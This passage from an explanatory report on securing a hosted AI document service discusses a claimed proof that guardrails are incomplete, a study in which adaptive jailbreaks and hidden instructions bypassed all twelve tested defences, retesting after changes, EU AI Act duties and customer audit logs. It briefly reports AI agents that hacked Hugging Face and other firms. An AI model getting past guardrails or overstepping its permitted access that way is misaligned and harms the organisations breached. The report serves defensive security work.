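5. That program needs a fixed number of bits, plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and *n* is 1 million, the total is about 10,020 bits. A program much shorter than *n* would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify such a proof.

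This argument shows that, for any checker, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. But those statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy, but that does not follow from the proof. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A service that refused every prompt would let no forbidden one through, though it would be useless. The program in step 4 even assumes that software can list the forbidden prompts.

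A second theorem covers real models, which limit prompt length. A tester could in principle list every prompt such a model accepts, but there would be far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words.

The proof concerns attacks through prompts. Vassilev counts protections for networks and systems among the guardrails, but the proof gives no reason to think that a clever prompt could forge the gateway's signature. Some security properties of ordinary software can also be proved. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove such properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

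Experiments give better support than the theorem for the claim that fixed guardrails fail. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and others bypassed all 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions that they tested. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. Their success rates were higher because they adapted their attacks to each defence.

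Based on the proof, NIST argues that organisations should stop treating AI security as a job they can finish. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt, so defenders can look for such prompts first and update their guardrails. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice even if the proof establishes less than NIST's announcement suggests.

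### What costs more to fix after launch

Testing before launch is still useful when a system is continuously monitored, because some test results stay valid much longer than others. A jailbreak test may be out of date within weeks, but a test showing that document workers cannot search the database remains valid until someone changes the database, the workers or their permissions.

Some flaws also become harder to fix each day after launch. Suppose the company forgets to label passages with their customer's name. Before launch, an engineer can correct the code and reload a few made-up documents. After 100 days, the service has processed a million real files, and the company has to work out who owns each one while customers are using them. A password written to the logs on the first day will also be in 30 days of backups by the end of the month.

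Closing the maintenance address before launch would take half a day. If someone discovered it six months later, the company would still need that half day, and would also have to search six months of logs, replace credentials and perhaps tell 200 customers that it could not rule out a leak. Closing the address then would not recover any documents that someone had already copied.

### Changes that call for a new test

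A launch decision applies to the service the testers examined, so the company should repeat part of the testing whenever a change could invalidate the evidence.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The file is safe to load, and the model resists known attacks | Import checks, prompt attacks and a rollback |
| New tool | A misled model can only produce a bad answer | The test in which a simple program follows every hidden instruction |
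| New data source | Every passage has the correct customer's label | Malicious uploads and searches for another customer's made-up phrase |
| New permission | An intruder who takes over that program cannot get much further | An assumed breach test that starts from that program |
| New inference-server version | Internal ports are closed and caches are separate | Port checks and the response-time test |
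| New type of customer | The threat model names the right attackers and harms | The ranking of outcomes, then any tests it affects |

A new type of customer can make existing safeguards inadequate even when the software has not changed. For example, separate caches for each customer are no longer enough once a law firm becomes the first customer with teams that must keep secrets from each other.

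NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys with a new version of a model. The Code of Practice tells developers to update their risk reports after serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model. The invented company could apply the same rule to infrastructure by reviewing its document workers whenever another company reports a break-in through file processing.

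The risk from small changes also adds up. If engineers make 40 changes a week and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a path to customer data, the chance that at least one will open such a path within a year is about 88%. The company can run its automatic tests on every release, repeat the relevant tests after each change in the table, and hold a full red-team exercise once a year even if no single change seems to justify one.

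### What the law requires

Some of the documents that a customer or regulator might cite are binding, while others are advice.

| Document | Status | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but postponed | Mainly developers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
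| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers of general-purpose models | When a developer signs it |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Voluntary | Organisations running models that others developed | Since April 2024 |

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for model evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows the testers to be internal or external.

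These duties fall on the developer of the model that the invented company licenses, not on the company itself. The developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. If it follows neither the Code nor a European standard, it has to show the European Commission that its own methods of meeting the duties are adequate.

Enforcement of the Act has barely begun. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases.

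Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. A July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement. National Law Review reports that it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2028.

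A service that answers questions about leases is probably not high-risk. If a customer wanted to use it to screen job applications, the company would need legal advice and a new threat model. The wording is also open to dispute, since "appropriate" and "adequate" don't specify particular safeguards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in both articles.

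### What evidence customers can ask for

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared the AI Act and six other groups of standards and rules. None required providers to let customers verify which model had answered a question or how many tokens they were paying for. The concern is realistic because, in a 2024 audit they cite, 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the Meta models they advertised.

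For now, customers can check little without the provider's help. They can compare a service's answers with those of the original model, but only if they have a copy of it. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware methods for protecting customers against a provider, and all ten needed the provider's cooperation. Some are also slow. One can prove that a particular model produced an answer, but each proof can take several minutes, which is too long for someone asking about a lease.

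Zhou and colleagues propose further work on attestation, faster proofs, and auditable logs of which model, configuration and policy produced each answer. They suggest sharing those logs with customers and regulators in a form that protects privacy. This is a research proposal, so a customer who wants such evidence has to require it in the contract.

The invented company could provide much of it. It already plans to keep a year of logs without the text of questions or answers, so it could add the model release, server version and access rules to each entry and sign it. An attestation of the worker's software would also help, because a signature alone would not rule out a false entry. Customers could also ask for the dates of the last rehearsals and a summary of the latest outside test, including what the testers could not attack. Each customer should receive only its own log entries, because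 even a log without text could reveal that another customer's lawyers spent a weekend searching merger documents.
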